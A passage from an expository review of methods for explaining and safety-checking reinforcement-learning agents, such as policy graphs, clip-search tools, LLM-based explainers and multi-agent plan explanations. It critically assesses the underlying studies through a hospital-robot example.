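Estimating the risk of a longer course of action may help with this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains a critic to estimate the risk of *options*, which are actions lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. In a small driving simulation, the critic correctly assigned a high risk to options that led into a military zone or past a school during school hours. Blocking risky options while the critic was still learning reduced total violations by 83 to 87 per cent compared with the two other methods that reliably completed the task. Using a critic trained in advance brought violations close to zero. It is also more useful to be told that the agent avoided a road because it passes a school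 than to be given a risk estimate for the next turn of the wheel.

Any repair changes the robot's policy, so the hospital has to restart its count of clean runs from zero. Repeated repairs also weaken the test. A robot whose collision rate is just above the limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and if the supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

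### How well the graphs match the agents

Shefin and colleagues measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps for each agent, averaging the results of five graphs:

| | Plain | Plain, with harmful actions | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions matched | 63.4% | 42.8% | 34.25% | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Task or safety label correct | – | – | 59.2% | 94.7% | – |
| Risk error | 44.5% | 43.1% | 33.2% | 48.4% | 62.8% |
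| Reward error | 30.4% | 39.2% | 32.6% | 27.4% | 25.6% |

The graphs correctly predicted the plain agent's action nearly two-thirds of the time, but the protected agents' actions only about a third of the time. A hospital would want to use the protected agents, so its operators could not rely on these graphs to anticipate the robot's next move.

The paper's introduction reports "less than 33.5% error in risk estimation, even under adversarial attacks". Only the AdvExRL agent's risk error is that low. The others range from 43.1 per cent, for the plain agent under attack, to 62.8 per cent. These percentages are normalized differences between the graph's estimates and the agent's, so an error of 33.5 per cent doesn't mean that the graph misjudges a third of all situations. They also leave out any error in the agent's own estimates, so a graph could match a critic exactly and still be wrong about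 how often the robot hits people.

The labels for task and safety decisions have a similar problem. They were 94.7 per cent accurate for RRL-MF, but the task policy made most of that agent's decisions, so a graph that labelled every decision a task decision would also have scored well. For AdvExRL, about four labels in ten were wrong.

### What users understood

The user study had 270 participants in nine conditions, one for each combination of three explanations and three protected agents. Some participants saw only the reward and risk estimates for particular states, some saw only the CAPS graph, and the rest saw xSRL's combination of the two. All watched videos of the agent succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. Finally,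 they judged which of two agents, one protected and one not, was safer.

| | Estimates only | Graph only | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unprotected agents | 48.14% | 60.37% | 60.37% |
| Correct answers, protected agents | 68.88% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Chose the safer agent, AdvExRL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| Chose the safer agent, RRL-MF | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Chose the safer agent, SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |

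Shefin and colleagues' results don't support their prediction that xSRL would work better than either of its parts alone for both protected and unprotected agents, although they conclude that the study confirmed it. For unprotected agents, xSRL and the graph alone had the same score. For protected agents, xSRL's lead was 3.7 points, or about 10 answers out of 270. The paper gives no significance test, but even if every answer were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +11 points.

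The evidence for adding a graph to the estimates is stronger. Participants with a graph gave more correct answers about both kinds of agent, with a gap of 12 points for unprotected agents. When the agent was AdvExRL, only 12 of the 30 people who saw estimates alone chose the safer agent, fewer than expected from guessing. With the graph, 25 people chose correctly, and 21 did with xSRL. Adding the estimates to the graph may have made this comparison harder, though a difference of four people could easily be chance.

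The researchers also predicted that agents with a separate safety policy would be easier to understand than SQRL. With xSRL, participants answered 81.1 per cent of questions correctly for AdvExRL, 78.9 per cent for RRL-MF and 72.2 per cent for SQRL, which fits the prediction. The reported scores with the graph alone were 80, 40.2 and 73.3 per cent, in the same order. The 40.2 is inconsistent with the overall average of 73.7 per cent and is probably a misprint for 67.8. With either figure, RRL-MF scored below SQRL, contrary to the prediction.

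The study also had no group that watched the videos without an explanation. Since the videos showed one agent failing and the other succeeding, many participants could have picked the safer agent without using the estimates or the graph.

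## Letting users question an agent

The designer of a policy graph or video summary decides in advance which question it will answer. HIGHLIGHTS, the summary method by Amir and Amir, shows the moments when the choice of action matters most. A night nurse may want to know what the hospital robot does when it meets a bed in the service passage. The summary may not include such a moment, and the nurse has no way to request one.

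If users choose the question, designers no longer have to guess which moments matter to users. Users can also follow up. If the robot backs out of the passage in every clip, the nurse can check whether it does the same without a load. But users have to know what to ask, and someone who has never thought about wet floors won't search for them. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024) suggest in *ASQ-IT* that users first watch a summary for a general impression, then search for particular behaviour.

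### A searchable library of runs

ASQ-IT is a system for finding video clips in an agent's recorded runs. Its developers tried it on a simulated car on a four-lane highway and on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river.

Before anyone asks a question, the system runs the agent in a simulator and stores the results. It needs no access to the network, the reward or the transition probabilities. An expert in the task chooses the predicates. "Lane 1" is true if the car is in the top lane, and "behind" is true if another car is ahead in the same lane. The system then reduces each frame of video to a short list of the predicates that are true, such as "lane 1, behind". The Frogger predicates also include the action the agent chose, so users can search for clips in which the frog hops backwards.

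The user fills in three parts of a query from menus: the first frame, the last frame, and a constraint on what happens in between. The constraint can require a condition to stay true, to change, or to be replaced by another. A part left blank matches anything. Even the simple highway menus allow 30,000 queries.

### From a menu choice to a clip

Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, finishes in lane 4, and at some point is not behind a car. The program translates these choices into a temporal-logic formula:

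(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "eventually" and G means "always". The part in brackets describes the first frame. F ¬behind requires at least one frame in which the car is not behind another car. F G lane-4 requires the car to be in lane 4 from some frame until the end, which for a finite clip means that the car is in lane 4 in the last frame.

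The program then builds an *automaton* from the formula. This is a simple machine that reads one frame at a time and keeps track of which parts of the formula it has matched so far. Take a recording of seven frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind a car | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The forward search looks for the earliest frame at which a matching clip could end. The automaton finds a possible start in frame 2, no car ahead in frame 5, and the car in lane 4 in frame 6, so it stops there. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from frame 6 to find where the clip starts. It passes frames 6, 5 and 4, where the car is not in lane 1, and stops at frame 3, where the car is in lane 1 behind another car. The user sees frames 3 to 6, and the search resumes at frame 7.

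The program reads each frame at most twice, so even a large library is quick to search. On average, turning a query into an automaton took 1.2 seconds, searching took 0.2 seconds and making the video took 0.4 seconds.

In frame 6 the car is behind another car again. The clip still matches, because the constraint requires only one frame without a car ahead. A user who thinks "changes" means the car ends up with a clear road would misread the result.

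### Why free text failed

In early pilot studies, Amitai and colleagues let people describe the clips they wanted in their own words. Participants wrote requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" and "The Frog gets across the obstacle the fastest." A program can't search for the first without knowing how many seconds count as taking time. It can't tell from one clip alone whether that clip matches the second, because "the fastest" depends on all the other runs.

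The researchers then taught participants to type queries into a template with a start state, forbidden actions and an end state. For example, "The frog crosses the river without turning back" became a clip that starts before the river, ends beyond it and contains no "down" action. These queries were much clearer. The final version replaced typing with menus to reduce effort and prevent spelling mistakes.

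### Two user studies

The first study tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. Forty online participants had about ten minutes of training, tried the system, and answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched a clip to a query, a description to a query, or a query to a description. The analysis left out two people who finished unusually quickly. Participants did significantly better on all six questions than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and on four of the questions about 90 per cent of answers were correct.

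About 90 per cent of the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the constraint on the middle of the clip. Ignoring a constraint could be serious in a hospital. If a query includes "keeps moving throughout", every clip will show the robot driving without stopping, and an operator who overlooks the constraint could conclude that the robot never stops.

The study also tested only whether people could recognise a correct query among four, which is easier than composing one. When asked what was missing, participants mostly wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars, which matter for collisions but were not in the menus.

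In the second study, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in artificial intelligence or machine learning looked for a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car in the lane below it on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five could watch 40 clips selected by the varied version of HIGHLIGHTS. All thought aloud during an interview with the first author.

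Participants began with an easier task, choosing the trigger for a different fault from a list of four. All eight ASQ-IT users succeeded by searching for the options until they found the right one. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and mostly relied on how often they had seen each option. For the car that caused collisions, everyone watched two clips, guessed the trigger, and then used their system to check. An exact final answer scored 3 points and a partly correct one scored 1.

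| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

ASQ-IT had the better final scores, but the groups were so small that the difference, four in eight against one in five, could easily be chance. The HIGHLIGHTS scores also fell partly because of how answers were scored. A list of first guesses that included the exact trigger earned 2 points, but the final answer had to be a single guess, so it could not score 2.

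How the students worked is better evidence. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first guesses, and four of those six improved their scores. One first guessed that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, then found the right trigger after nine queries. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one. They couldn't request the clips they needed to test their guesses, and the clips they got often showed the moments before a crash but not what caused it.

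The planted trigger was a combination of two menu options, so ASQ-IT users could search for it directly. If the trigger had been driving above a certain speed, the menus would have had no option for it. A hospital that uses such a system needs to let users report missing predicates, and it needs to add those predicates to the menus.

### When a search finds no crash

One student in the second study added a difficult destination to a query, partly to see whether the agent would fail to reach it. The experimenter had to explain that the system returns only clips that match the whole query, so it never shows failed attempts. Similarly, a nurse who searches for runs that start at the pharmacy and end at the ward will see only completed deliveries, even if half the runs fail.

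An assessor could instead search for contact with a person. If the search finds nothing, the library contains no such event, but the robot may still hit people. Amitai and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a matching clip if there is one in the recording, but this guarantee doesn't cover unrecorded runs. If the simulated corridors were always empty, the search could never find a collision. Even realistic runs are not enough if few of them cover the dangerous places. By the rule of three, 30 runs through the lift lobby without a collision are compatible with a collision rate there of up to about 10 per cent.

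A search can also miss events that are in the library, for example because the predicate for contact is too narrow. ASQ-IT discards clips above a set length, so a query that starts at the pharmacy could leave out a collision late in the run. The search resumes after the end of each match, so it skips any match that overlaps the previous one. The version in the second study showed at most four clips at a time, picked at random from all the matches, so users could easily miss a rare event among hundreds of ordinary ones.

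For a safety question, the assessor should therefore search for the event itself, without a starting condition or a length limit, and see the counts. The message "12,000 runs searched; a person stepped out within two metres in 340 of them; no contact in any" is much more informative than "No clips found", because the assessor can work out from it that the contact rate in that situation could still be as high as 0.9 per cent.

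A single clip can show that an agent is capable of something. One recording of the robot touching a person disproves the claim that it never touches anybody, provided the recording comes from the installed version and the simulator is accurate. Searching clips is therefore a good way to find exceptions to a rule. To test the explanation that the robot stops whenever a person is near, the assessor can search for clips in which it keeps moving near a person.

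No number of clips can prove that an agent "never" or "always" does something, which takes a guarantee such as one from model checking. Engineers can use the same formula to search the library and to check the model. For example, searching the library for F contact finds recorded collisions, and a model checker can calculate its probability over every run the model allows.

### Asking about a single moment

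A user who has found a puzzling clip may want to ask about one decision in it. *Interactive Explanations* describes a tool for this, tested on a copy of the video game Super Mario Bros. The user pauses the video, goes back to the frame where the behaviour began, and asks either why the bot did what it did or why it didn't do something else. The tool simulates the next two seconds for the bot's action and for an alternative. The alternative is the user's suggestion or, if the user only asked "why", the bot's second-best action. For "why didn't" questions, the tool also looks for a change in the situation that would make the bot take the suggested action.

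The user can then repair the behaviour by choosing a better action, a goal and the features that matter. The bot trains in a small test environment until it reaches the goal three times. After that, the program copies the new behaviour to every state with the same values for those features. A repair takes between 5 and 30 seconds.

Thirteen people who weren't experts in reinforcement learning tried to repair a bot that failed at three points in a level. Twelve got it to the end, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Five couldn't make all the changes they wanted. Nine preferred using only "why didn't" questions, because these let them compare the bot's choice with the action they thought best. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed to the repairs.

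Using this kind of repair on the hospital robot would be risky. A change made for one doorway would affect every doorway with the same features, and the paper acknowledges that contradictory repairs can produce new unwanted behaviour. A two-second forecast would also miss a bed twenty seconds away. The tool's wording is another problem, because it describes any outcome with a probability of up to 10 per cent as "impossible".

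Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, compare an agent's behaviour with rules that people have written in temporal logic. The user picks a step in a recorded run, and their method, Interactive Rule Status Assessment, gives each rule one of four labels:

- *active*: the rule applies and its outcome is still open
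- *satisfied*: the agent fulfils the rule at this step
- *inactive*: the run keeps the rule, but nothing is pending at this step
- *violated*: the run breaks the rule

The researchers tested it on a 3,400-step run of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. One rule was that the agent couldn't have a stone pickaxe until it had both cobblestone and a stick. At step 600 this rule was active, and the breakdown showed the agent had a stick but no cobblestone. Each query took about 2.5 seconds.

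Developers can use the same labels to see what an agent is learning. In a treasure hunt, the agent had to pick up a key and then open a door. At one point in training it usually reached the key, but it went on to open the door in only 1 of 25 test runs. Twenty rounds of training later, it did so in 11 of 25. A graph of the average reward would show that the agent had improved, but not at which part of the task.

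Operators could misread two of the labels. The rule "if a person is near, stop at the next step" is inactive throughout a run in which nobody comes near the robot, but this doesn't show that the robot would stop. The method also needs the complete recording, so a rule broken at step 500 already counts as violated at step 10, and the method can't warn anyone while the robot is running. Brindise and colleagues leave to future work both live use and tests of whether the labels help people.

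### Causal answers to "why" and "why not"

Every "why" question implies a comparison with some alternative, a point that *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes from the psychologist Denis Hilton. A nurse who asks why the robot took the service passage may want to know why it didn't take the main corridor, or why it didn't wait for the lift. These questions have different answers, so an interface should let the nurse name the alternative.

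Naming the alternative action in a question also makes the answer shorter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied agents that choose actions from programmed beliefs, goals and plans. Explaining why an agent did one thing instead of another took significantly less text than explaining the action in full, and there was some evidence that people preferred the shorter answers and trusted the system more. In some situations, though, a full explanation was worse than none. Unlike neural networks, these agents contain explicit reasons that a program can look up.

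An explanation of a learned agent's decision may describe causes in the environment or causes in the network. Amitai and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Madumal and colleagues that builds a graph of how actions affect the environment and uses it to give causal explanations of individual decisions. With this method, the hospital robot's screen might read "waiting lets the corridor clear, which prevents a collision". That could be true of the corridor even if the network waited because it detected a handrail. Finding out why the network waited still requires a test that changes its input.

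*TalkToAgent* answers "why not" questions by simulating the alternative. Users can propose a different action, a different style, such as "more conservative", or a different control rule. Its test agent controls the water levels in a system of four connected tanks. At one moment the agent let the level in one tank move the wrong way before correcting it. When the program simulated the opposite behaviour, the level in that tank improved at once, but the level in another got worse, and so did overall control. This result helps to justify the agent's action over that alternative, but it does not show that the network chose the action for that reason.

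Some tools that answer "why" questions are not causal. *Why?* presents PolicyExplainer, which fits a decision tree to the agent's choices and bases its answers on the features the tree uses. For the hospital robot, such a tree could predict the stops about equally well by splitting on handrails instead of patients.

### Language models as interpreters

A language model lets people question an agent in their own words. *TalkToAgent* uses one to choose an explanation tool for each question. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions, and the smallest model tested did so for 88.7 per cent. If the model chooses the wrong tool, the user may get a correct answer to a different question, so the screen should state which question the program answered.

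When a user proposes a new control rule, one language model writes the code, a second checks that it does what the user wanted, and a third suggests corrections. The checks caught some rules the first model had invented, and the corrections greatly reduced failures. The researchers tested the system only on the water tanks and did not run a user study.

Invented content is harder to catch when the language model writes the explanation itself. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such content by fitting a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. For each decision, they gave the language model the tests in the tree that led to the action. These explanations contained significantly fewer inventions than explanations based on recorded states and actions, and helped people predict what the agent would do next.

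However, the participants struggled to tell which statements the language model had made up. The explanations contained other errors too. In a simulated search and rescue task, an expert checked 20 explanations of decisions an agent made while exploring with a long-term goal. Of these explanations, 90 per cent correctly identified the agent's strategy, but only 25 per cent identified its goal.

An explanation can contain invented details even when the language model correctly predicts the agent's next action. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, found no significant correlation between how often the model invented details and how well it predicted the next action. The model sometimes invented more when given recorded states and actions than when given no information about the agent's behaviour, because without any information it made more cautious statements.

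Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, graded language models without human judges. They used seven environments small enough for a model checker to calculate the right answers, and asked the models questions such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, and whether a group of states contains a dead end, from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. Most of the questions were deliberately hard. Qwen3.5 scored 85 per cent, Gemma 4 31B scored 70 and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 43, compared with 51 for random answers.

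Questions about dead ends were the hardest overall. In two of the seven environments, even Qwen3.5 got only half of them right, no better than chance. This weakness is worrying for safety because a robot entering a narrow passage may be in no immediate danger but have no way out. All three models are open-weight, and stronger ones may do better. But the questions were about the best possible behaviour in each environment, so a language model could answer them all correctly and still be wrong about what a particular robot does.

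Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, use the language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. Ordinary software then summarises the matching records, and a fixed template turns the summary into a sentence. The researchers also tried three language models for writing the answer, but all three left out some information. The software's summaries are incomplete too, because it drops infrequent combinations of conditions. For safety questions, the software should list these rare cases separately.

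Limiting the language model to translation is the safest of these designs for the hospital, because the answer then comes from the records. The translation can still be wrong, and even a better model can't know how many seconds a nurse means by "takes time". The program should therefore show how it has interpreted the question, for example "clips in which a person is within two metres and the robot keeps moving for at least three seconds", and let the nurse correct it before the search begins.

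## Explaining what a team does and answering questions about its plans

Two of the hospital's robots may have to push a bed out of a corridor before a third can deliver medicines. A ward manager watching them might ask why they don't fetch the linen first and move the bed afterwards. The answer depends on how the robots work together, so the manager can't find it in a single robot's log.

Kayla Boggess and Lu Feng of the University of Virginia and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University did much of the work on such questions. They describe a team's behaviour by which tasks it completes, which robots complete them, and in what order.

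### Charts and questions for centralized teams

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended policy graphs from one agent to a team. Each state in the graph combines predicates for all the robots, such as "victim detected". The graph for three robots with three tasks had 63 states and 577 transitions, too many to read. Their program therefore finds the most probable path from the start to the end of the mission and turns it into a chart, with a row for each robot and a column for each moment when robots completed a task.

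Even the most probable path may be uncommon. If a path has seven moves with a probability of 0.8 each, the team follows it in only 21 per cent of runs. A chart should include this percentage.

The program also answers "when" and "why not" questions using Quine–McCluskey minimization, as Hayes and Shah did for single robots. For "what" questions, it counts the relevant actions and reports the most frequent one. Hayes and Shah's original method ran for over an hour on some teams of four or more and gave answers with irrelevant conditions. For example, it reported that a drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and a ground vehicle does not detect the fire. Boggess and colleagues had an engineer list which robots and predicates matter for each task. With this filter, the program answered that the drone rescues the victim when the drone and a ground vehicle both detect the victim.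 It answered every test question within four seconds, even for 19 robots.

In a study of 116 people, participants answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. However, the filter relies on the engineer's assumptions, so if the drone had learned to react to the fire, the filter would have hidden that.

### Why don't they do A, then B, then C?

Those questions concern single decisions. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let users ask about a whole plan. The user sees a chart of what the team usually does and proposes an alternative by listing tasks in order and the robots that should do each one. The team may do any unlisted task at any time.

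The program translates the list into temporal logic. For three tasks, the formula is

P>0 [F (A ∧ F (B ∧ F C))].

F again means "eventually", and P>0 means "with a probability above zero". The formula is true if the team might eventually complete A, later B, and later still C.

A model checker then searches for such a path in a model of the team's policy. Each state of the model records which robots have completed which tasks, and the transitions come from recorded runs. If the checker finds one, the program reports that the plan is feasible.

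If the model contains no such path, the recordings may have missed one, so the program collects more. It scores each state in the model by how many of the plan's tasks the team has completed in the right order, and rules out states where the team has already departed from the plan. It starts new runs from the states with the highest scores, breaking ties in favor of those with the fewest recordings. In the experiments, it made ten of these runs, each up to 50 steps long, added them to the model and checked the plan again.

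If the plan still fails, the program looks for the reasons:

1. It finds the first task in the plan that the team can't complete as requested.
2. It collects the states in which any robots completed that task, and finds the shortest description that separates them from all other states.
3. It compares the description with the user's plan and turns the difference into a sentence.
4. It corrects the plan and checks it again.

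The program repeats these steps until the corrected plan is feasible, so the user gets a reason for every failure. If no recording shows the team completing a task, the program reports this to the user and drops the task from the plan.

### Fire, obstacle and victim

In the paper's main example, three robots have to put out a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. Their usual plan is:

| | First | Second | Third |
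|---|---|---|---|
| Robot I | – | Obstacle | Victim |
| Robot II | Fire | Obstacle | – |
| Robot III | Fire | – | Victim |

A user asks why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first, after which robot I would rescue the victim alone and robots II and III would fight the fire.

The model contains no path on which the team starts with the obstacle. By the time robots I and II have removed it, robots II and III have always put out the fire. A robot can complete only one task per step and robot II worked on both, so the team must have put out the fire first. The first explanation is therefore that the robots must fight the fire before they can remove the obstacle.

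The program moves the fire task to the front of the plan and checks again. The first two tasks now work, but the third fails because robot I never rescues the victim without robot III. The second explanation is that robot I needs robot III's help. The program adds robot III to the rescue, which makes the plan match the usual one, and stops.

Both explanations describe what this team learned to do, although the program words them as things the robots "cannot" do. The fire might physically block the way to the obstacle, or the robots might simply have learned to deal with the fire first. The program would give the same explanation in either case, but a developer could get the requested plan by retraining the robots only in the second. To find out which case applies, the developer could try to steer the robots to the obstacle in a simulator while the fire is still burning.

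### How far to trust the answer

A plan counts as feasible even if the team would follow it only once in 10,000 runs. An operator choosing between plans also needs to know how likely the team is to follow each one, and a model checker can estimate that probability from the same model.

The program can also answer "yes" wrongly. Boggess and colleagues offer a proof that every plan the program accepts is feasible, but it establishes only that each step of the path occurred in some run, not that all the steps could occur in the same run. Suppose the hospital robots can fetch linen and load medicines in either order, but have enough charge left for a delivery only if they fetch the linen first. The model's states record completed tasks but not battery charge, so the model could combine the start of one run with the end of another. It would then contain a path on which the robots load the medicines,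 fetch the linen and make the delivery, which never happens. The program could avoid this error by showing the user a complete recorded run that follows the plan.

A "no" answer is even less certain. Boggess and colleagues conclude that a plan is infeasible "with high probability" if the extra runs are numerous and long enough, but they don't calculate that probability for the ten runs they used. If the team would follow a plan in 5 per cent of runs from some state, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of ten runs from that state would show it. The program starts its ten runs from different states, so only one may start from that state. By the rule of three, it would take 300 runs without a success to show that the team follows the plan less than 1 per cent of the time.

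The program took up to 24 seconds to confirm a feasible plan. The slowest check of an infeasible plan, for nine robots and five tasks, took 127 seconds.

### What people learned from the explanations

The researchers tested the explanations on 88 people, mostly young adults recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant saw the team's usual plan, an infeasible alternative and an explanation of why the alternative would fail, then decided whether a third plan was feasible. Participants got an average of 3.1 of 4 questions right with the new explanations, compared with 0.6 with explanations adapted from a method for single agents.

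The single-agent method explained only the first failure in a plan and sometimes missed that a task needed two robots. In the example above, its users would learn that the fire comes before the obstacle but not that robot I needs help with the victim. The third plan put the fire first but left robot I to rescue the victim alone, so these users would have thought it feasible. This probably explains why their score of 0.6 is lower than the 1.3 expected from random choices among "yes", "no" and "not sure". The study is good evidence that a partial explanation can mislead people, and weaker evidence for this particular way of finding the complete one.

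Participants also rated the new explanations as more satisfying and more useful for answering the questions, but not as significantly better at showing how reliable or trustworthy the robots were. The researchers point out that people learn little about reliability from missing conditions.

### Combining separate logs

These methods need a record of the whole team on one timeline. A decentralized team may leave only separate logs, each listing one robot's tasks in order. Without a shared clock, nobody can tell whether robot 2 fetched the linen before or after robot 1 loaded the medicines. But if two robots push a bed together, they finish at the same moment, so their logs can be aligned at that point.

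*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses these shared tasks to build a *Hasse diagram*, a graph in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first came earlier. The diagram leaves out any arrow that the others already imply.

Suppose the logs of three hospital robots are:

- Robot 1: load cabinet, move bed, deliver cabinet
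- Robot 2: fetch linen, move bed
- Robot 3: load cabinet, deliver cabinet

The program begins with a start node. From robot 1's log, it adds nodes for loading the cabinet, moving the bed and delivering the cabinet, joined by arrows in that order. From robot 2's log, it adds a node for the linen. The bed already has a node, so the program adds robot 2's name to it and draws an arrow from the linen to the bed. Robot 3's log contains no new tasks, so the program only adds robot 3's name to the loading and delivery nodes and draws an arrow between them. It then removes this arrow because the route through the bed already shows that loading came before delivery.

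Leaving out the start node, the finished diagram contains these arrows:

- load cabinet (1, 3) → move bed (1, 2)
- fetch linen (2) → move bed (1, 2)
- move bed (1, 2) → deliver cabinet (1, 3)

The ward manager can see from this diagram that robot 2 fetched the linen before robot 3 helped deliver the cabinet, although the two robots never worked together and neither robot's log records this order. The manager still cannot tell whether robot 2 fetched the linen before or after the loading.

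Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves the order of tasks in every robot's log and that each robot's full list of tasks appears along some path. This requires every task to have its own name. If two robots separately log "collect waste", the program will put both robots' names on one node, and they will appear to have worked together.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the lack of a shared clock rather than from the robots. The agents in the 2022 and 2023 experiments were also trained to act on local observations, but the researchers recorded them all together and so knew the order of their tasks. If the hospital synchronised its robots' clocks, it would also know the order in each run, though the order might still vary between runs.

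### "Must" and "may"

The program answers questions using diagrams it builds from many simulated runs. To answer "When do these robots do this task?", it finds the task in each diagram and checks which other tasks the arrows place before or after it. It marks the rest as uncertain. It then simplifies the conditions with Quine–McCluskey minimization and words those that remain with "must" if their order is known and "may" if it is uncertain.

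If all the runs looked like the example, the answers would take this form:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 move the bed? | The robots must load the cabinet and fetch the linen first. |
| When do robots 1 and 3 load the cabinet? | Robot 2 may need to fetch the linen first. |
| Why don't robots 1 and 2 move the bed when the team has only loaded the cabinet? | Robot 2 must fetch the linen first. |
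| What happens after robot 2 fetches the linen? | Robots 1 and 2 move the bed. Robots 1 and 3 may also load the cabinet. |

The second answer is easy to misread. The logs don't show the order of the two tasks, and they contain no evidence that loading depends on the linen. An operator who reads "may need to" might still hold the cabinet back until the linen arrives. "The order of these two tasks is unknown" would be clearer.

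"Must" can also be misleading, because it refers to the order in the recorded runs and doesn't show what a robot reacted to. Robot 1 may move any bed that is in its way and have no information about the linen.

The published procedure for "what" questions has a more serious weakness. If a task directly follows the one in question in any diagram, the procedure lists it as certain to come next. If robot 1 delivered the cabinet after moving the bed in 99 runs and went to its charger in one, both tasks would appear on the list. The study's interface introduced such lists with "These tasks will be completed next". In the largest foraging test, the answer listed eight of the nine tasks as certain to follow. The program should report how often each task came next.

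### Small diagrams and long answers

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds with up to nine robots. For comparison, they adapted CAPS to draw a separate policy graph for each robot, and applied Hayes and Shah's method to each graph to answer questions. The table gives the results for "when" questions and for the size of the summaries, based on 100 runs of each team:

| | Search and rescue | Foraging | Warehouse | Pressure plates |
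|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Tasks | 7 | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Nodes in a Hasse diagram | 8 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| Nodes in the separate graphs | 534 | 723 | 1,274 | 265 |
| "Must" conditions | 9 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| "May" conditions | 2 | 11 | 153 | 3 |
| Conditions with the older method | 54 | 104 | 267 | 20 |

Comparing 8 nodes with 534 overstates the new method's advantage, because a Hasse diagram covers one run while the separate graphs cover all 100. A diagram also has exactly one node for each task and one for the start, so it can't grow however complicated the team's behaviour is. In search and rescue, the 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, with 800 nodes in all.

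The researchers note that those 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows. But two diagrams with the same number of arrows can put the tasks in completely different orders, so this is little help in predicting what the team will do. They also suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but all 100 are different, so none is more frequent than the others.

The method worked worst in the warehouse. Its answer listed 153 conditions, too many to be useful, and all were uncertain, meaning that they may have to happen first. Boggess and colleagues attribute this result to the robots working very independently of one another. The diagrams fit that explanation, since they had 20 nodes and 19 arrows, too few for any task to bring two robots' separate histories together. A smaller warehouse test, with three robots and four tasks, gave two uncertain conditions and again no certain ones.

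Hospital delivery robots are probably more like the warehouse robots than the rescue team, since most of them work alone most of the time. When the logs contain no fixed order, the program should report that in one sentence. In *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess (2025) proposed shortening long answers with a language model, though this would not supply the missing order and, as Boggess warned, might alter important information.

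### Two small user studies

In the first study, 20 people used both kinds of summary to answer questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and whether one task always came before another. They got 4.25 of 6 questions right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs.

For each of the three most frequent plans, participants saw a table of robots and tasks, a list of ordering rules, and the plan's likelihood, but no Hasse diagram. The result therefore supports putting the whole team into one table but doesn't show whether people can read the diagrams. Participants rated the new summaries higher for completeness but not significantly higher on the six other scales.

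Separate graphs can also mislead people about the team. Suppose two hospital robots follow one of three plans:

| Share of runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | North wing | South wing |
| 30% | South wing | North wing |
| 30% | South wing | Charger |

The south wing is the most common destination for both robots. Robot 1 goes there in 60 per cent of runs and robot 2 in 40 per cent. The two are never there together, although someone who reads the two graphs side by side would expect them to be.

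In the second study, 21 people used the explanations to predict what robots would do. They got significantly more answers right with the new method for all three types of question, and the average gain for each type was more than twice its standard deviation. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales and took no longer to answer.

These gains partly reflect the choice of questions. One question asked participants to select every task that "could occur" next, and another offered "maybe" as an answer. The older method leaves out uncertain conditions, so its users often lacked the information they needed. The "when" questions concerned four robots with four tasks, and the study didn't test anything like the warehouse answer, which has 153 conditions.

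### Summaries of joint actions

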